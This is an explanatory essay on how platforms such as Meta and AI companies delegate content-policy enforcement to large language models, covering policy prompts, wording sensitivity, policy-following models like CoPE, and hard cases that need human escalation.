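# What platform moderation history teaches about delegating policy enforcement to LLMs

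## How platforms enforce written rules, and where LLMs enter

Content moderation means deciding whether posts, messages or accounts break a platform's rules, and acting on the decision. At a social media company, the trust and safety team writes the rules, runs their enforcement and handles abuse. It publishes one set of rules for users, which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, calls its Community Standards. It also keeps reviewer guidelines, which tell human reviewers in more detail how to apply the public rules. For about two decades, human reviewers and fairly simple software applied the rules. Companies are now giving a growing share of this work to large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and can read a policy and judge whether a post breaks it.

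Facebook and Instagram users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), and the company removed less than 1% of it. No company can have a person review every piece, so much of enforcement consists of choosing what to review.

### One post, from report to statistics

Suppose someone on Instagram posts a photo of wrapped sweets with the caption "new menu, message me" and an electric plug emoji, which in some circles means a drug dealer. The post may be advertising either drugs or sweets.

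Meta can find the post in two ways. One is proactive detection, in which software scans content without waiting for a complaint. Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and detected more than 97% of them proactively, as The New Indian Express reported in *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). It also removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025 and detected 92% of them proactively, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). These percentages are shares of what Meta caught, so they don't measure recall, the share of all violations that the system acted on.

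The other way is a report from a user, and the law has some influence on how platforms design reporting. In November 2026 Meta agreed to let users in the EU report illegal content in two clicks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). The change settled a case under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets duties for online platforms on notices, appeals, risk assessment and reporting.

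Suppose a neighbour reports the sweets. The report joins a long queue. Between 2020 and 2022, Meta's Adult Nudity team alone received over a million reported pieces of content a day, a former member recalls in *Who watches the automated watchmen*, a post on the blog of the moderation vendor Checkstep. Ranking software orders the queue, typically by how severe the suspected violation is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Meta began using LLMs at this stage fairly early. They remove posts from the queue when the company is sure that there is no violation, which gives reviewers more time for the doubtful ones, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. If such a model classified the seller as a baker, it would close the report without human review. If the model was wrong, this would be a false negative, a violation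 that the system leaves alone.

Otherwise the post goes to a reviewer, often employed by an outside contractor, who compares it with the guidelines. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that Meta has paid for such work. A reviewer who cannot settle the case can escalate it to someone with more expertise or authority. Meta penalizes violations. It may take down the post, and for serious or repeated violations it may disable the account or inform the police.

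The seller then gets a notice and can appeal. LLMs are used at this stage too. *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), found that platforms use them to notify users as well as to remove content. On Facebook, an AI support assistant helps people see why their post was removed and how to appeal. A few disputes go to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but not its recommendations.

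In the last step, which users don't see, Meta measures how well the whole system works. It samples the content it has acted on, and reviewers label whether each item broke the rules. Meta uses these labels to estimate precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct. If the seller had really been a baker, the removal would count as a false positive, an action against content that did not break the rules. Meta uses a separate sample to estimate prevalence, which it defines as the share of content views that were of violating content. The Content Policy, Integrity and Global Operations teams contribute to the published figures, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*.

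These numbers depend on whoever labels the samples. Meta attributed a rise in the measured prevalence of nudity in the third quarter of 2025 largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which had altered how reviewers labelled the samples. In March 2026 Meta announced that it was bringing AI tools into prevalence measurement as well.

### From word lists to models that read the policy

Platforms have automated the decision in three ways, and each asks something different of the people behind it.

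The oldest automated method is the word list. Software compares a post with a list of slurs or other banned terms and flags any match. People only have to write the list and keep adding to it. Hash-matching does something similar for images, comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of files that reviewers have already identified. Both methods are cheap to run and predictable, but neither takes context into account. The post about sweets would pass a word list, because a list that included "menu" would also flag posts from restaurants.

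The second generation is the classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to score content for one kind of violation. The team sets a threshold, and the system acts on content that scores above it. A classifier can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, but people must first label thousands of examples. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe et al., 2026), a survey with a corresponding author at Google, describes this labelling as the main bottleneck. New slang appears faster than people can label it, and annotation can delay retraining by weeks. Classifiers also tend to miss sarcasm and coded phrases.

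A classifier learns from the judgements of people who had read the written rule, not from the rule itself, so when the team changes the rule, somebody has to relabel examples and retrain the model. The judgements are also noisy. In one large collection of subtly toxic statements that the survey covers, human annotators agreed only moderately on which were harmful.

To enforce a rule with an LLM, the team writes a policy prompt, which contains the policy text and instructions for enforcing it, and the model applies it to each post. Changing the rule can be as simple as editing the prompt. The model can also give a reason for its decision, and if it has access to the seller's other posts and prices, it could consider them along with the emoji.

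People still have plenty of work to do, but it is different work. They have to write the policy precisely enough for a model to follow, assemble cases with agreed answers, check the model against them, and find out whether it tends to flag too many posts or too few. Kath and colleagues report a 2025 comparison in which two models trained to follow instructions, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, labelled too few posts as abusive. LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, whose developers had tuned them on human ratings of their answers, labelled too many. These tendencies held across several datasets and prompts. Those models are now old and current ones may behave differently, but a platform that switches models could change its enforcement without changing its written policy.

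The newer methods have not replaced the older ones. Running a large LLM over every post is often too slow and expensive for a big platform, so Kath and colleagues describe a system in which small, fast models screen everything and pass unclear cases to the LLM. LLMs also produce training data for the small models. In one experiment in the survey, three LLMs voted on labels for 48,330 items of possible media bias. Classifiers trained on those labels came close to or beat classifiers trained on expert labels, and they outperformed the LLMs that had produced the labels. The result may not fully carry over to detecting abuse, but it shows how an LLM can shape a platform's decisions without processing live posts.

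Labelling by LLM needs checking too. When researchers asked LLMs to explain toxic posts, the models often cleaned up the language and left out the cues a classifier would need. The researchers had to rework the prompts and compare the output with human-written explanations.

### Why platforms delegate

Platforms were automating enforcement to handle the volume of content long before LLMs. LLMs lower the cost of judgements that used to need a person.

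Whether saving money is the main reason for the change is disputed. The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that Meta could save billions of dollars, and its sources said the main purpose was to help pay for the company's enormous investments in AI. Meta denies this, according to heise online's summary of the report, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The company says its reason is quality, citing internal tests in which LLMs made fewer errors than people and found more violations. Meta could have both reasons.

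Speed matters most where violators adapt to enforcement. In announcing its rollout, Meta (2026) singles out drug sales and scams as areas where people constantly change tactics, and argues that the new systems can respond faster to events. This is plausible because a team can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, while a classifier may need weeks of new labeling.

Meta claims that its new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas its earlier ones worked in around 80 languages. The gain is hard to judge because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a count of languages, and 80 well-chosen languages would already reach a large share of internet users. The announcement also gives no error rate for any single language, which is what matters to people who post in languages the companies have served badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights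 group, cites leaked Meta documents in which the algorithms for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. EFF considers automated moderation even worse in less-resourced languages. LLMs may well do better than those older systems, but being able to process a language doesn't mean they can enforce rules well in it.

The remaining reason is the harm to reviewers, who may spend whole shifts looking at killings and abuse. Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks better suited to technology. This is a serious argument for delegation, perhaps the best one, but people still have to label disturbing material before a model can learn from it. Kenyan contractors did this for an earlier ChatGPT model for less than $2 an hour, according to a 2023 Time investigation recounted in RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). Workers also don't necessarily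 benefit when the task goes away. More than 1,000 Kenyan annotators lost their jobs after Meta ended a major contract in February 2026.

### How far Meta has gone

Meta automated moderation before it used LLMs. The former employee writing for Checkstep dates the early automated tools to around 2017 and recalls that much of the work became heavily automated during the pandemic.

In January 2025 Meta narrowed its proactive enforcement to illegal content and the most severe violations. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, complained that scanning for every kind of violation had led to too many mistakes. Meta was cutting back its older automation at about the time it began trying out LLMs.

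The tests became public during that year. In December 2025 Meta reported that LLMs had outperformed its existing automation and its human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities, a common tactic of scammers. It planned to move to the new models "over the next few years", with less human review in areas that are easy to automate.

On March 19, 2026, Meta formally announced that it would deploy the systems across its apps and rely less on outside vendors. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a model with its most experienced reviewers before the model makes real decisions, and deploys it only after it has consistently beaten current methods. This test is sensible, and it depends on keeping enough experienced reviewers to compare against. Meta plans to strengthen its own specialist team even as it reduces its use of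 contractors.

Three months later, the change looked much faster than "the next few years". In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that LLMs had taken over about half of all requests for human review at Meta. The report relied on four people familiar with the matter and covered advertisements as well as posts, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Meta planned to go further by the end of the year. According to heise online, AI would handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content, while according to the Chinese summary, human review of some types would fall by more than 90%. Neither summary names the types.

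The "half" refers to requests for human review, the cases that the older system would have sent to a person. Classifiers and matching software already made many decisions without a reviewer, so the figure is weak evidence of the LLMs' share of all enforcement. Still, it is in one way more striking than a share of all decisions would be, because the cases that reached people were presumably the ones that the older software could not settle.

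The Financial Times also reports that Meta had used Google's Gemini and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. According to heise online, the training material included human reviewers' earlier decisions on appeals, so the new system relies partly on the judgement of the people it is replacing. If human appeal decisions become rare, Meta would need another way to get new ones for training. Some employees think the rollout is going too fast, which Meta disputes.

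The prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits LLMs, which the company deployed to close gaps in enforcement. LLM enforcement may explain the fall, but a change in measurement could account for some of it. Meta had said in March that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence, and it had attributed two recent rises in the nudity figures to changes in labelling. The published figures do not separate the effect of enforcement from the effect of measurement.

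Meta reserves several tasks for people: writing the policies, training and evaluating the models, and making what it calls the most complex and high-impact decisions. Its two examples of such decisions are final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. It does not list appeals over a single deleted post. According to the Chinese summary of the June report, human reviewers usually handle appeals, but it is unclear what happens in practice, even for account bans. In July 2026, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the only way to contest a wrongful ban was often more AI. It may be that a person does make the final decision but many users never reach that stage.

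Outside guidance has come later than the rollout. According to the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board was still researching its advice to the industry in October 2026, months after LLMs had reportedly taken over half of the review requests.

### The same task at an AI company

AI companies also have written rules about what people may do with their models, and they enforce them much as platforms do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a useful example because it publishes an outline of its process.

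OpenAI looks for violations with all three generations of automation, using blocklists and hash-matching, classifiers, and reasoning models, which are LLMs that work through a problem step by step before they answer. It also takes reports from users and outsiders. Staff may then review what the tools have flagged, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026. Penalties range from a warning, through limits on sharing content, to the loss of the account. The company considers the law, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations when choosing a penalty.

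Unlike posts on a social network, most ChatGPT conversations are private exchanges between one user and a model. If someone asks the model for help with a scam, no other user sees the request and can report it. User reports can help with material that people share, such as the customised versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI lists in a public store, but for private conversations the company has to depend far more on its own detection. On Instagram the usual penalty is to take down a post, but a private conversation has no other readers to protect, so restricting the account matters more.

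OpenAI commits to little in the later steps. It "may" notify the user with details and reasons, and it "may" reassess a decision after the user appeals by email or through the support desk. If the appeal succeeds, OpenAI reverses the penalty. The outline does not specify whether a person or a model decides the appeal.

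## How a written policy becomes a decision

When Facebook started in 2004, it had no clear policy on what people could post. It published its Community Standards in 2011, with a section on hate speech about 50 words long. In that section, the company asked users for "mutual respect", welcomed discussion of ideas and institutions, and called it a serious violation to single people out for their race, religion, sex or one of several other characteristics. The section did not define hate speech or give examples.

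*Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) traces how the section of Meta's policy grew to about 300 words by May 2018 and 1,600 by the end of 2024. Meta cut it to roughly 1,300 in January 2025. The paper argues that this detail may matter less than it seems, because an LLM does not apply a detailed rule the way the rule's writers expect.

### Why the rules grew

By 2024 Meta defined hate speech as a direct attack on people, rather than on concepts or institutions, on the basis of a protected characteristic. It listed the characteristics, defined an attack and the terms within that definition, such as slurs and harmful stereotypes, and gave examples. The examples included comparisons to cockroaches, so a reviewer no longer had to decide whether comparing an ethnic group to them was dehumanizing.

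Meta's policy also made exceptions for people who quoted hate speech to condemn it, cursed at a gender after a break-up, or kept men out of a breastfeeding group. It sorted attacks into two tiers of severity, with dehumanizing comparisons in the first and insults and calls for exclusion in the second. Some distinctions were very fine. For example, the first tier covered an attack on all members of a religion but not the same attack on members whom the post described as violent criminals. The policy's change log lists 25 dates between May 2018 and February 2024, eight of them in 2020.

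When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, it told reviewers to remove several listed things and anything else that was "sexually explicit". In *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI*, Dave Willner (2024), who helped write Facebook's earliest content policies and later led trust and safety at OpenAI, says the reviewers immediately began taking down photos of people kissing and holding hands. They had followed the instruction, but "sexually explicit" meant something different to them.

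Even experienced reviewers with a shared background can disagree about how to classify the same material. Willner recalls asking twelve full-time employees, who had done the work for a year, to classify child sexual abuse material without talking to each other. They agreed only about 40% of the time. Meta's 2024 policy page mentions more than 15,000 reviewers, and reviewers can leave quickly. Willner puts the average stay in Airbnb's outsourced trust and safety teams at about nine months. A company cannot bring that many people to a common understanding through conversation, especially when turnover is high, so it tries to write the understanding down.

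How much policy a platform can write down depends on how much its reviewers can remember. Willner estimates that someone who makes a thousand decisions a day can use perhaps five or six pages. Most reviewers read the rules, apply them a few times, and then work from rough memory until someone corrects them. Much of the detail therefore went into other documents. Facebook's contractors also had to follow a 15,000-word file of "Known Questions", according to a 2019 investigation by The Verge, summarized in Yang and Crosier Samuel's notes on a Harvard course.

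The public word counts therefore understate how far the rules grew. Facebook moved much of its internal guidance into the public standards in April 2018. But The Independent reported in January 2025 that the public text was still only a summary of far more detailed rules, which the company usually keeps secret. Willner describes most companies' public standards as "basically like PR" for their real rules.

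Meta's January 2025 rewrite shortened the policy without making it much vaguer. In 2024, the policy listed "mentally ill" and "abnormal" among the insults that people could not aim at a protected group. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) documents that the new version explicitly allows allegations of mental illness or abnormality based on gender or sexual orientation. Many people objected, but a reviewer could apply the new permission about as mechanically as the old ban.

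### Rules and standards

The difference between the policies of 2011 and 2024 is what legal theorists call the difference between rules and standards. A rule fixes in advance which facts matter and what follows from them, while a standard names a general criterion and leaves the person who applies it to decide which facts matter. In the usual example, a law against driving faster than 50 miles per hour is a rule, and a law against driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard.

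The choice between a rule and a standard determines who makes the decision. With a speed limit, the legislature makes nearly all of it in advance, and the police officer only checks the driver's speed. With a ban on "unreasonable speed", the officer and the judge decide afterwards. Drivers can predict how a rule will apply to them, but it will also catch some who were safe and miss some who were reckless below the limit. A standard can handle those cases better but leaves more room for bias. It is also easier to write than a rule but takes more work to apply, which is one reason why a company with billions of posts would prefer rules.

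Most real policies mix rules and standards. "Mutual respect" was a standard. Meta's 2024 policy was much closer to a set of rules, but it still left part of some decisions to whoever applied it. Many of its lists of examples began with "including but not limited to", so reviewers had to extend the lists themselves. Meta also banned comparisons with animals "culturally perceived as inferior" and reserved the right to remove a post when the speaker's intention was unclear.

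### The argument about "rules by the millions"

Keydar and colleagues argue that platforms now write rules but enforce them like standards. With a word list, anyone can find the entry that triggered a removal, and a classifier relies only on its labelled examples. An LLM draws on associations learned from a vast amount of text unrelated to the platform's policy. It may recognize that a post about "global bankers" refers to Jews even if the policy never mentions the phrase. This is useful, but it also means that the model's concept of hate speech can influence the decision along with the platform's.

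They don't think "standard" quite describes this, because a judge who applies a standard weighs reasons and values. The model combines an enormous number of learned patterns, each of which works somewhat like a tiny rule about words and context. They call this "rules by the millions". It has the flexibility of a standard, but nobody wrote the tiny rules or can read them.

In one example, Google's Gemini was given a one-sentence definition of hate speech and asked to label three versions of a claim that Jews own nearly every major US television channel. Gemini labelled the bare claim hate speech, and did the same when the post attributed the claim to the political strategist Steve Bannon. When the post attributed it to the New York Times, Gemini labelled it not hate speech.

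The test shows that a few words of context can reverse a label, and that the definition in the prompt does not explain why. It is weaker evidence for Keydar and colleagues' larger claim that the model is sensitive to relevant context and stable when irrelevant details change, because the three versions differ only in attribution and so cannot show stability. More importantly, the prompt gave only a broad standard, "attacks or incites hatred," which left almost everything to the model, much as the 50 words of 2011 left almost everything to reviewers. Meta's 2024 policy lists claims that Jewish people control media institutions among its harmful stereotypes, so a model given that text would have had less to decide.

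Human reviewers also follow written rules less closely than the argument suggests. If they work from a rough version of the rules in their heads, as Willner describes, platforms never enforced the written text exactly. The "tiny rules" are an analogy, since Keydar and colleagues do not identify or count any inside a model. Still, a company that gives an LLM a detailed policy needs to know how much of the decision the text controls. It could try to increase that control by writing a better prompt, training the model to follow the text, or asking the model a narrower question.

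### What goes into a policy prompt

A policy prompt has to supply everything a human reviewer would get from training, guidelines and a supervisor. Researchers at Spotify describe a fairly typical prompt that they built for an experiment on users' typed requests to create playlists.

The input, which is the content for the model to judge, comes first. In the Spotify experiment, it was one line of text. For a social media post, it might include the image, the surrounding conversation and the account's history. The model cannot consider anything the platform leaves out of the input.

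The next step is to write the model's instructions. The Spotify team told the model that it was a content moderation assistant and should sort the input into one of several categories. They listed each category by name, such as hate or self-harm, with a description of what it covered. A team can also add examples of posts that do and don't break the rule.

The researchers restricted the model's output to one label from the list of permitted categories, because the software that turns the answer into an action can do little with a paragraph of text.

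A team can also ask the model for the reason behind a label. Keydar and colleagues think such reasons give only an impression of explainability. Willner accepts that they may not be real reasoning but thinks this hardly matters for revising a policy. When he disagrees with a label, he asks the model why, and the answer often points to wording he can fix. Once, the answer persuaded him that the model's label was more faithful to his policy than his own. Both views can be right, because a reason can help a writer find an ambiguous phrase without accurately describing what produced the label. Changing the phrase and seeing whether the label changes is a safer check.

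With an LLM, policy writers can test a change in wording within minutes by rerunning the same posts. Willner compares the old way of drafting policy to astrology, because writers had to guess how reviewers would react to their words and waited a long time to find out. He reports that after a week or two with GPT-4, he and a few engineers had a written policy that led the model to the same decision as him more than 90% of the time. This is one expert's recollection of agreement with his own judgement, but it suggests that a carefully written policy can determine most decisions.

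### How much the wording matters

The Spotify experiment measured how rewording a policy without changing its meaning affects a model's labels. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, worked with moderators to assemble 2,115 labelled playlist requests. They wrote the same policy in several styles, including bulleted, concise and verbose versions, one with altered punctuation, and one in simple language for human annotators. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, then labelled the requests five times for each style.

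The version with bullet points was the most accurate and the verbose one the least. Changing the file format, for instance from plain text to XML or JSON, also changed accuracy. Most importantly, two prompts with nearly equal accuracy gave different labels to some of the same requests. The version with altered punctuation was right 78.90% of the time and the concise one 78.97%, a difference well within chance.

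Two prompts can have the same overall accuracy and still decide many posts differently. If each is wrong on 21% of posts, they could agree on every post or, if they never make the same mistake, disagree on 42%. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would think the prompts were interchangeable, even though a punctuation choice would determine whether some users' posts stayed up. Researchers call this kind of disagreement predictive multiplicity, and it also affects trained classifiers.

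Palla and colleagues also started with a one-line description of each category and added detail in stages. The hate category began as a ban on inciting violence or hatred against people with listed characteristics, and later versions added slurs, calls for violence or exclusion, dehumanizing statements and praise for hate groups. Average accuracy rose as the policy became more detailed, although some categories gained more than others. This fits with the poor result for the verbose style, which made the prompt longer without adding information.

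More detail probably helps only up to a point. Willner points out that large models can take in hundreds of pages, far more than a reviewer can. But Palla and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models did worse as their input grew, well before it reached the maximum length, and also when the relevant passage was moved to another position. Giving a model all 15,000 words of Known Questions might not work as well as giving it only the part that applies.

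Larger models were less sensitive to style, but even among the most capable ones that Palla and colleagues tried, accuracy on hate was about five points higher with the annotators' version than with the bulleted one. The overall averages were nearly the same. All of these models are now old, and current ones are probably less sensitive. A platform can check by running several phrasings of its policy on the same posts and looking at both the average and which posts change label.

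A better prompt partly addresses Keydar and colleagues' objection, because it can leave many fewer decisions to the model. But a decision may still depend on wording that the policy team didn't care about.

### Who controls the prompt

Editing a sentence in a prompt is a policy decision if that sentence determines what happens to posts, whoever makes the edit. This includes an engineer converting a policy from paragraphs to bullet points, though the engineer may think of it as formatting. Palla and colleagues expect that policy writers will need some knowledge of machine learning, and that engineers will shape policy without being trained to. They recommend logging every change to a prompt and the reason for it, much as programmers keep a version history for code.

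It is unclear how many changes to a policy's wording should be recorded, since documenting every comma could be a burden. Version control software makes the changes easy to store, but testing them is harder. Even a full log cannot show whether a bad decision came from the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it, or both. Outcomes can also change when a company updates the model but keeps the same prompt.

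Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) make a stronger objection in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, though they argue it without an experiment of their own. They point out that a platform's prompt is usually only one of several sets of instructions given to the model. The model developer's instructions take priority over its customers' instructions, which take priority over those of end users. A moderation team may believe that it is writing firm rules when the developer's instructions, which it doesn't control, can override them.

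How much this matters depends on who runs the model. Meta has its own model, so it can control every layer of instructions. A volunteer who moderates a forum with a commercial chatbot can't control the higher layers and may not know what they contain.

Neumann and colleagues worry most about volunteer moderators. In self-governing communities, members write the rules, argue about hard cases and revise the rules accordingly. If a model decides the cases, moderators get less practice and the community learns less. Moderators may also keep the prompt secret so that people can't get around it, or reword the community's rules so the model handles them better. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human decisions, because a model cannot take responsibility for what it does.

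They are right that a prompt gives no guarantee, but neither did reviewer guidelines, as the photos of people holding hands show, and at Meta's scale a person cannot make every decision. Their point about responsibility is a stronger reason to make someone answerable for the prompt and its results than to have a person decide each case. The concern about lost practice seems strongest for small communities, where members govern themselves largely by arguing over cases.

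### Training a model to follow the text

A company could train out any built-in assumptions a general-purpose model has about what is harmful. But Keydar and colleagues warn that training a model on large numbers of examples that follow the platform's rules could make it very literal, so that it loses the sensitivity to context that made an LLM attractive.

That reply assumes a model that learns one set of rules. Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti, who ran Meta's civic integrity work from 2015 to 2021, instead wanted a model that would apply whatever policy it received, including one it had never seen. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, a model with 9 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), small enough to run on a single consumer-grade graphics processor.

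The main idea was to train the model on the same post several times, each time with a different policy and sometimes with a different correct label. An insulting remark might violate a broad policy that covers subtle slights but be allowed under a narrow one that bans only threats of violence. The model has to use the policy text to label both cases correctly, because knowing what hate speech usually looks like would lead it to get one of them wrong.

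The team wrote a moderate policy for each of seven subjects, including hate speech, harassment and drug sales, plus four stricter or looser versions of each policy. For some subjects they also made small edits, such as removing one group from the protected list. The result was up to about 25 policies per subject, all applied to the same posts.

The method works only if each policy gives a clear right answer for each post. "Prohibit offensive content about protected groups" is too vague, because a model could succeed by predicting what people find offensive. If the policy defines violence and lists the protected groups, the model has to use the policy's text. Chakrabarti and colleagues require an agreement score of at least 0.9 out of 1 between people who apply the policy independently.

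To reach it, they had an LLM reword each draft without changing its meaning. A moderation tool built on GPT-4 labelled the same posts under both wordings, and the team read only the posts where the labels differed. They fixed the phrases that caused the differences and repeated the process until agreement between the two sets of labels was above 0.9. Any policy team could use this method to find ambiguity. However, it measures whether one tool gives the same labels under two wordings, and several people might still disagree about what the policy means. If the tool made the same mistake under both wordings, the team would not have seen it at this stage.

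The table compares CoPE with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number that is low if either is low.

| Test | CoPE: precision / recall / F1 | GPT-4o: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (team's own test) | 89% / 93% / 91% | 97% / 78% / 87% |
| Hate speech (outside test, Ethos) | 80% / 88% / 84% | 91% / 78% / 84% |
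| Toxic speech | 93% / 87% / 90% | 64% / 89% / 75% |
| Sexual content | 96% / 83% / 89% | 95% / 72% / 82% |
| Self-harm | 83% / 93% / 88% | 84% / 93% / 88% |
| Harassment | 69% / 78% / 73% | 100% / 17% / 30% |

CoPE matched or beat a far larger model on every row. The team held back some policies and posts from training, so the model could not have memorized the answers. But the held-back policies had the same writers and format as the training policies, so the outside test, where CoPE only tied with GPT-4o, is probably a better guide to how it would do on other people's rules. GPT-4o is also well behind current models. Harassment was the hardest subject for CoPE, and Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether the cause was their data or the subject itself. They tested only in English.

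OpenAI released two larger models for the same job in October 2025, and anyone can download them. The platform supplies its policy when it uses a model, and the model shows its full reasoning along with the label, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for subjects too subtle for a small classifier, for platforms with too few examples to train one, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed.

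TechInformed reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models beat the reasoning version of GPT-5 on the company's internal test of applying several policies at once. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on a large set of labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks.

A small experiment from the Harvard course also suggests that training can matter more than instructions. A student compared two versions of one model, one with extra safety training, under instructions ranging from none to 30 rules. How often the model refused users' requests differed much more between the versions than between the sets of instructions. The experiment didn't test how the models moderated posts, so it supports the point only loosely.

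Models of this kind weaken Keydar and colleagues' reply about training, because CoPE learned to follow the text more closely without becoming literal about one platform's rules. But the problem remains, since about one in nine of the posts that CoPE flagged on the team's own hate speech test did not break the policy. CoPE also outputs only a 0 or a 1, which doesn't show which phrase it relied on. The OpenAI models give reasons, but it is uncertain what those reasons are worth.

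### Asking a narrower question

The remaining option is to leave the model less to decide. In the Gemini test, "is this hate speech?" combined at least two questions: whether the post contains a claim that Jews control the media, and whether the person posting it endorses, reports or condemns that claim. The answer to the first is presumably yes for all three versions. If a platform asked the questions separately, it could see that the attribution affected only the second answer, and its policy team could decide what an attribution should change.

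Narrow questions can leave out things a policy needs to consider. Chakrabarti and colleagues kept their policies testable partly by excluding anything a reader could not settle from the text, such as whether a claim is true or what the author intended. Meta's 2024 policy depended on intention in several places, including its exceptions for people who quote hate speech to condemn it and for those who reclaim slurs. Palla and colleagues worry that platforms will gradually prefer rules that models handle well to rules that serve their users. A team that drops intention from its policy because it is hard to test is making that choice, perhaps without noticing.

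An invented example shows both the gain and the cost. Suppose a platform has a one-line rule: "Don't promote drugs." To promote could mean to sell, to praise or to joke about. Two reviewers could easily disagree, and a model would fill the gap from its training. Rewritten in roughly the format that Chakrabarti and colleagues use, the rule might look like this:

- A drug is any substance on the attached list, under its ordinary name or a slang name on the list.
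- A post breaks the rule if it names a drug and also offers to supply it, asks to buy it or advertises a price for it.
- News reports and warnings that quote such an offer do not break the rule.
- A borderline example: "What does coke even cost these days?" does not break the rule, because the writer is not asking to buy any.
- Answer 1 if the post breaks the rule and 0 if it does not, then quote the words that met each condition.

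The first post reads "Two grams of coke left, 60 each, message me." It names a drug and offers to supply it, so the answer is 1. The one-line rule would have given the same result, as it would for most blatant cases.

The second post reads "Mushrooms did more for me than ten years of therapy." The old rule could be read as allowing or prohibiting this, since it praises a drug. Under the new rule, assuming these mushrooms are on the list, the answer is 0 because the post names a drug but doesn't offer one. Some people on the policy team may dislike that result. They can now argue about whether to ban praise, and if they decide to, they can add a condition and rerun their test posts.

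The third is the photo of wrapped sweets with the caption "new menu, message me" and an electric plug emoji. The post contains an offer but no drug from the list, so a model that follows the text should answer 0. A model that has learned what the emoji means in some circles might answer 1 anyway, using the discretion that Keydar and colleagues describe. That produces the better result if the seller is a dealer, but if the seller is a baker, the platform has removed a post that broke no written rule.

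The prompt asks for the words that met each condition, so the model would have to quote something as the name of a drug. If it quoted the emoji, a reviewer could see that it had gone beyond the list. The team could then add the emoji to the list, which would catch more dealers but also some people selling phone chargers. Or it could require other evidence from the account, such as earlier posts that name a drug, and pay to include those posts in the input.

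## Edge cases: context, language and escalation to people

The photo of the sweets is a hard case because nothing in the post shows what the seller is selling. Many hard cases also depend on facts outside the post, such as the rest of the conversation, who is speaking, or how people talk in one city. People quote insults to condemn them, satirists write in the voice of the bigots they mock, and a gay man may call himself something that would be an attack from a stranger. More context would settle most of these cases.

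Other cases stay hard even with full context. Everyone agrees that the post breaks the rule, but removing it still seems wrong, perhaps because it is important news or because the people who wrote the rule never imagined such a post. Someone then needs the authority to make an exception.

### When the rule gives a bad result

In 1972 the photographer Nick Ut took a Pulitzer Prize-winning picture of a nine-year-old girl, Kim Phuc, running naked from a napalm attack in Vietnam. In 2016 a Facebook reviewer removed it from a Norwegian author's account. The newspaper Aftenposten posted the photo in protest, and Facebook removed that post too. It then removed the photo again when Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, put it on her page.

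The reviewer had applied the rule as taught. Two former employees told Reuters that Facebook's trainers had used this photo as an example of what to remove, because it showed a naked child, in distress, photographed without her consent (Toh, 2016, *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform’s Biggest Content Controversies*). If Facebook had tested reviewers on a reference set, a fixed collection of cases with agreed answers, a reviewer who left the photo up would have lost a point.

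Facebook at first defended the removal, arguing that it was hard to allow one photograph of a nude child and not others. This was a reasonable worry, because the company was receiving more than a million complaints a day and an exception for historic photos would require every reviewer to judge what is historic. But its executives restored the photo the next day, and in October the company said it would give more weight to news value.

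Five years later, a case from Colombia exposed a problem with the exception for news value itself. In May 2021, during large protests against the government, a regional news outlet's Facebook page shared a 22-second video of marchers chanting at the president. The chant included one use of a Spanish word that Facebook lists as a slur against gay men. About 19,000 people viewed the post and fewer than five reported it. A human reviewer removed it, and a second human review upheld the removal after the user appealed.

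In its *Colombia protests* decision, the Oversight Board accepted that a video broke Facebook's hate speech rule and that none of the rule's listed exceptions applied. The Board still ordered Facebook to restore the video, because the company had a separate "newsworthiness allowance" for rule-breaking posts of public interest. Facebook could apply this allowance only if the first reviewers escalated the post to its policy team, which they had not done. The company had not published criteria for when reviewers should escalate.

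Escalation might not have kept the video up. Facebook told the Board it did not think the public interest outweighed the harm of the slur. The Board had the same facts and policy but weighed them differently.

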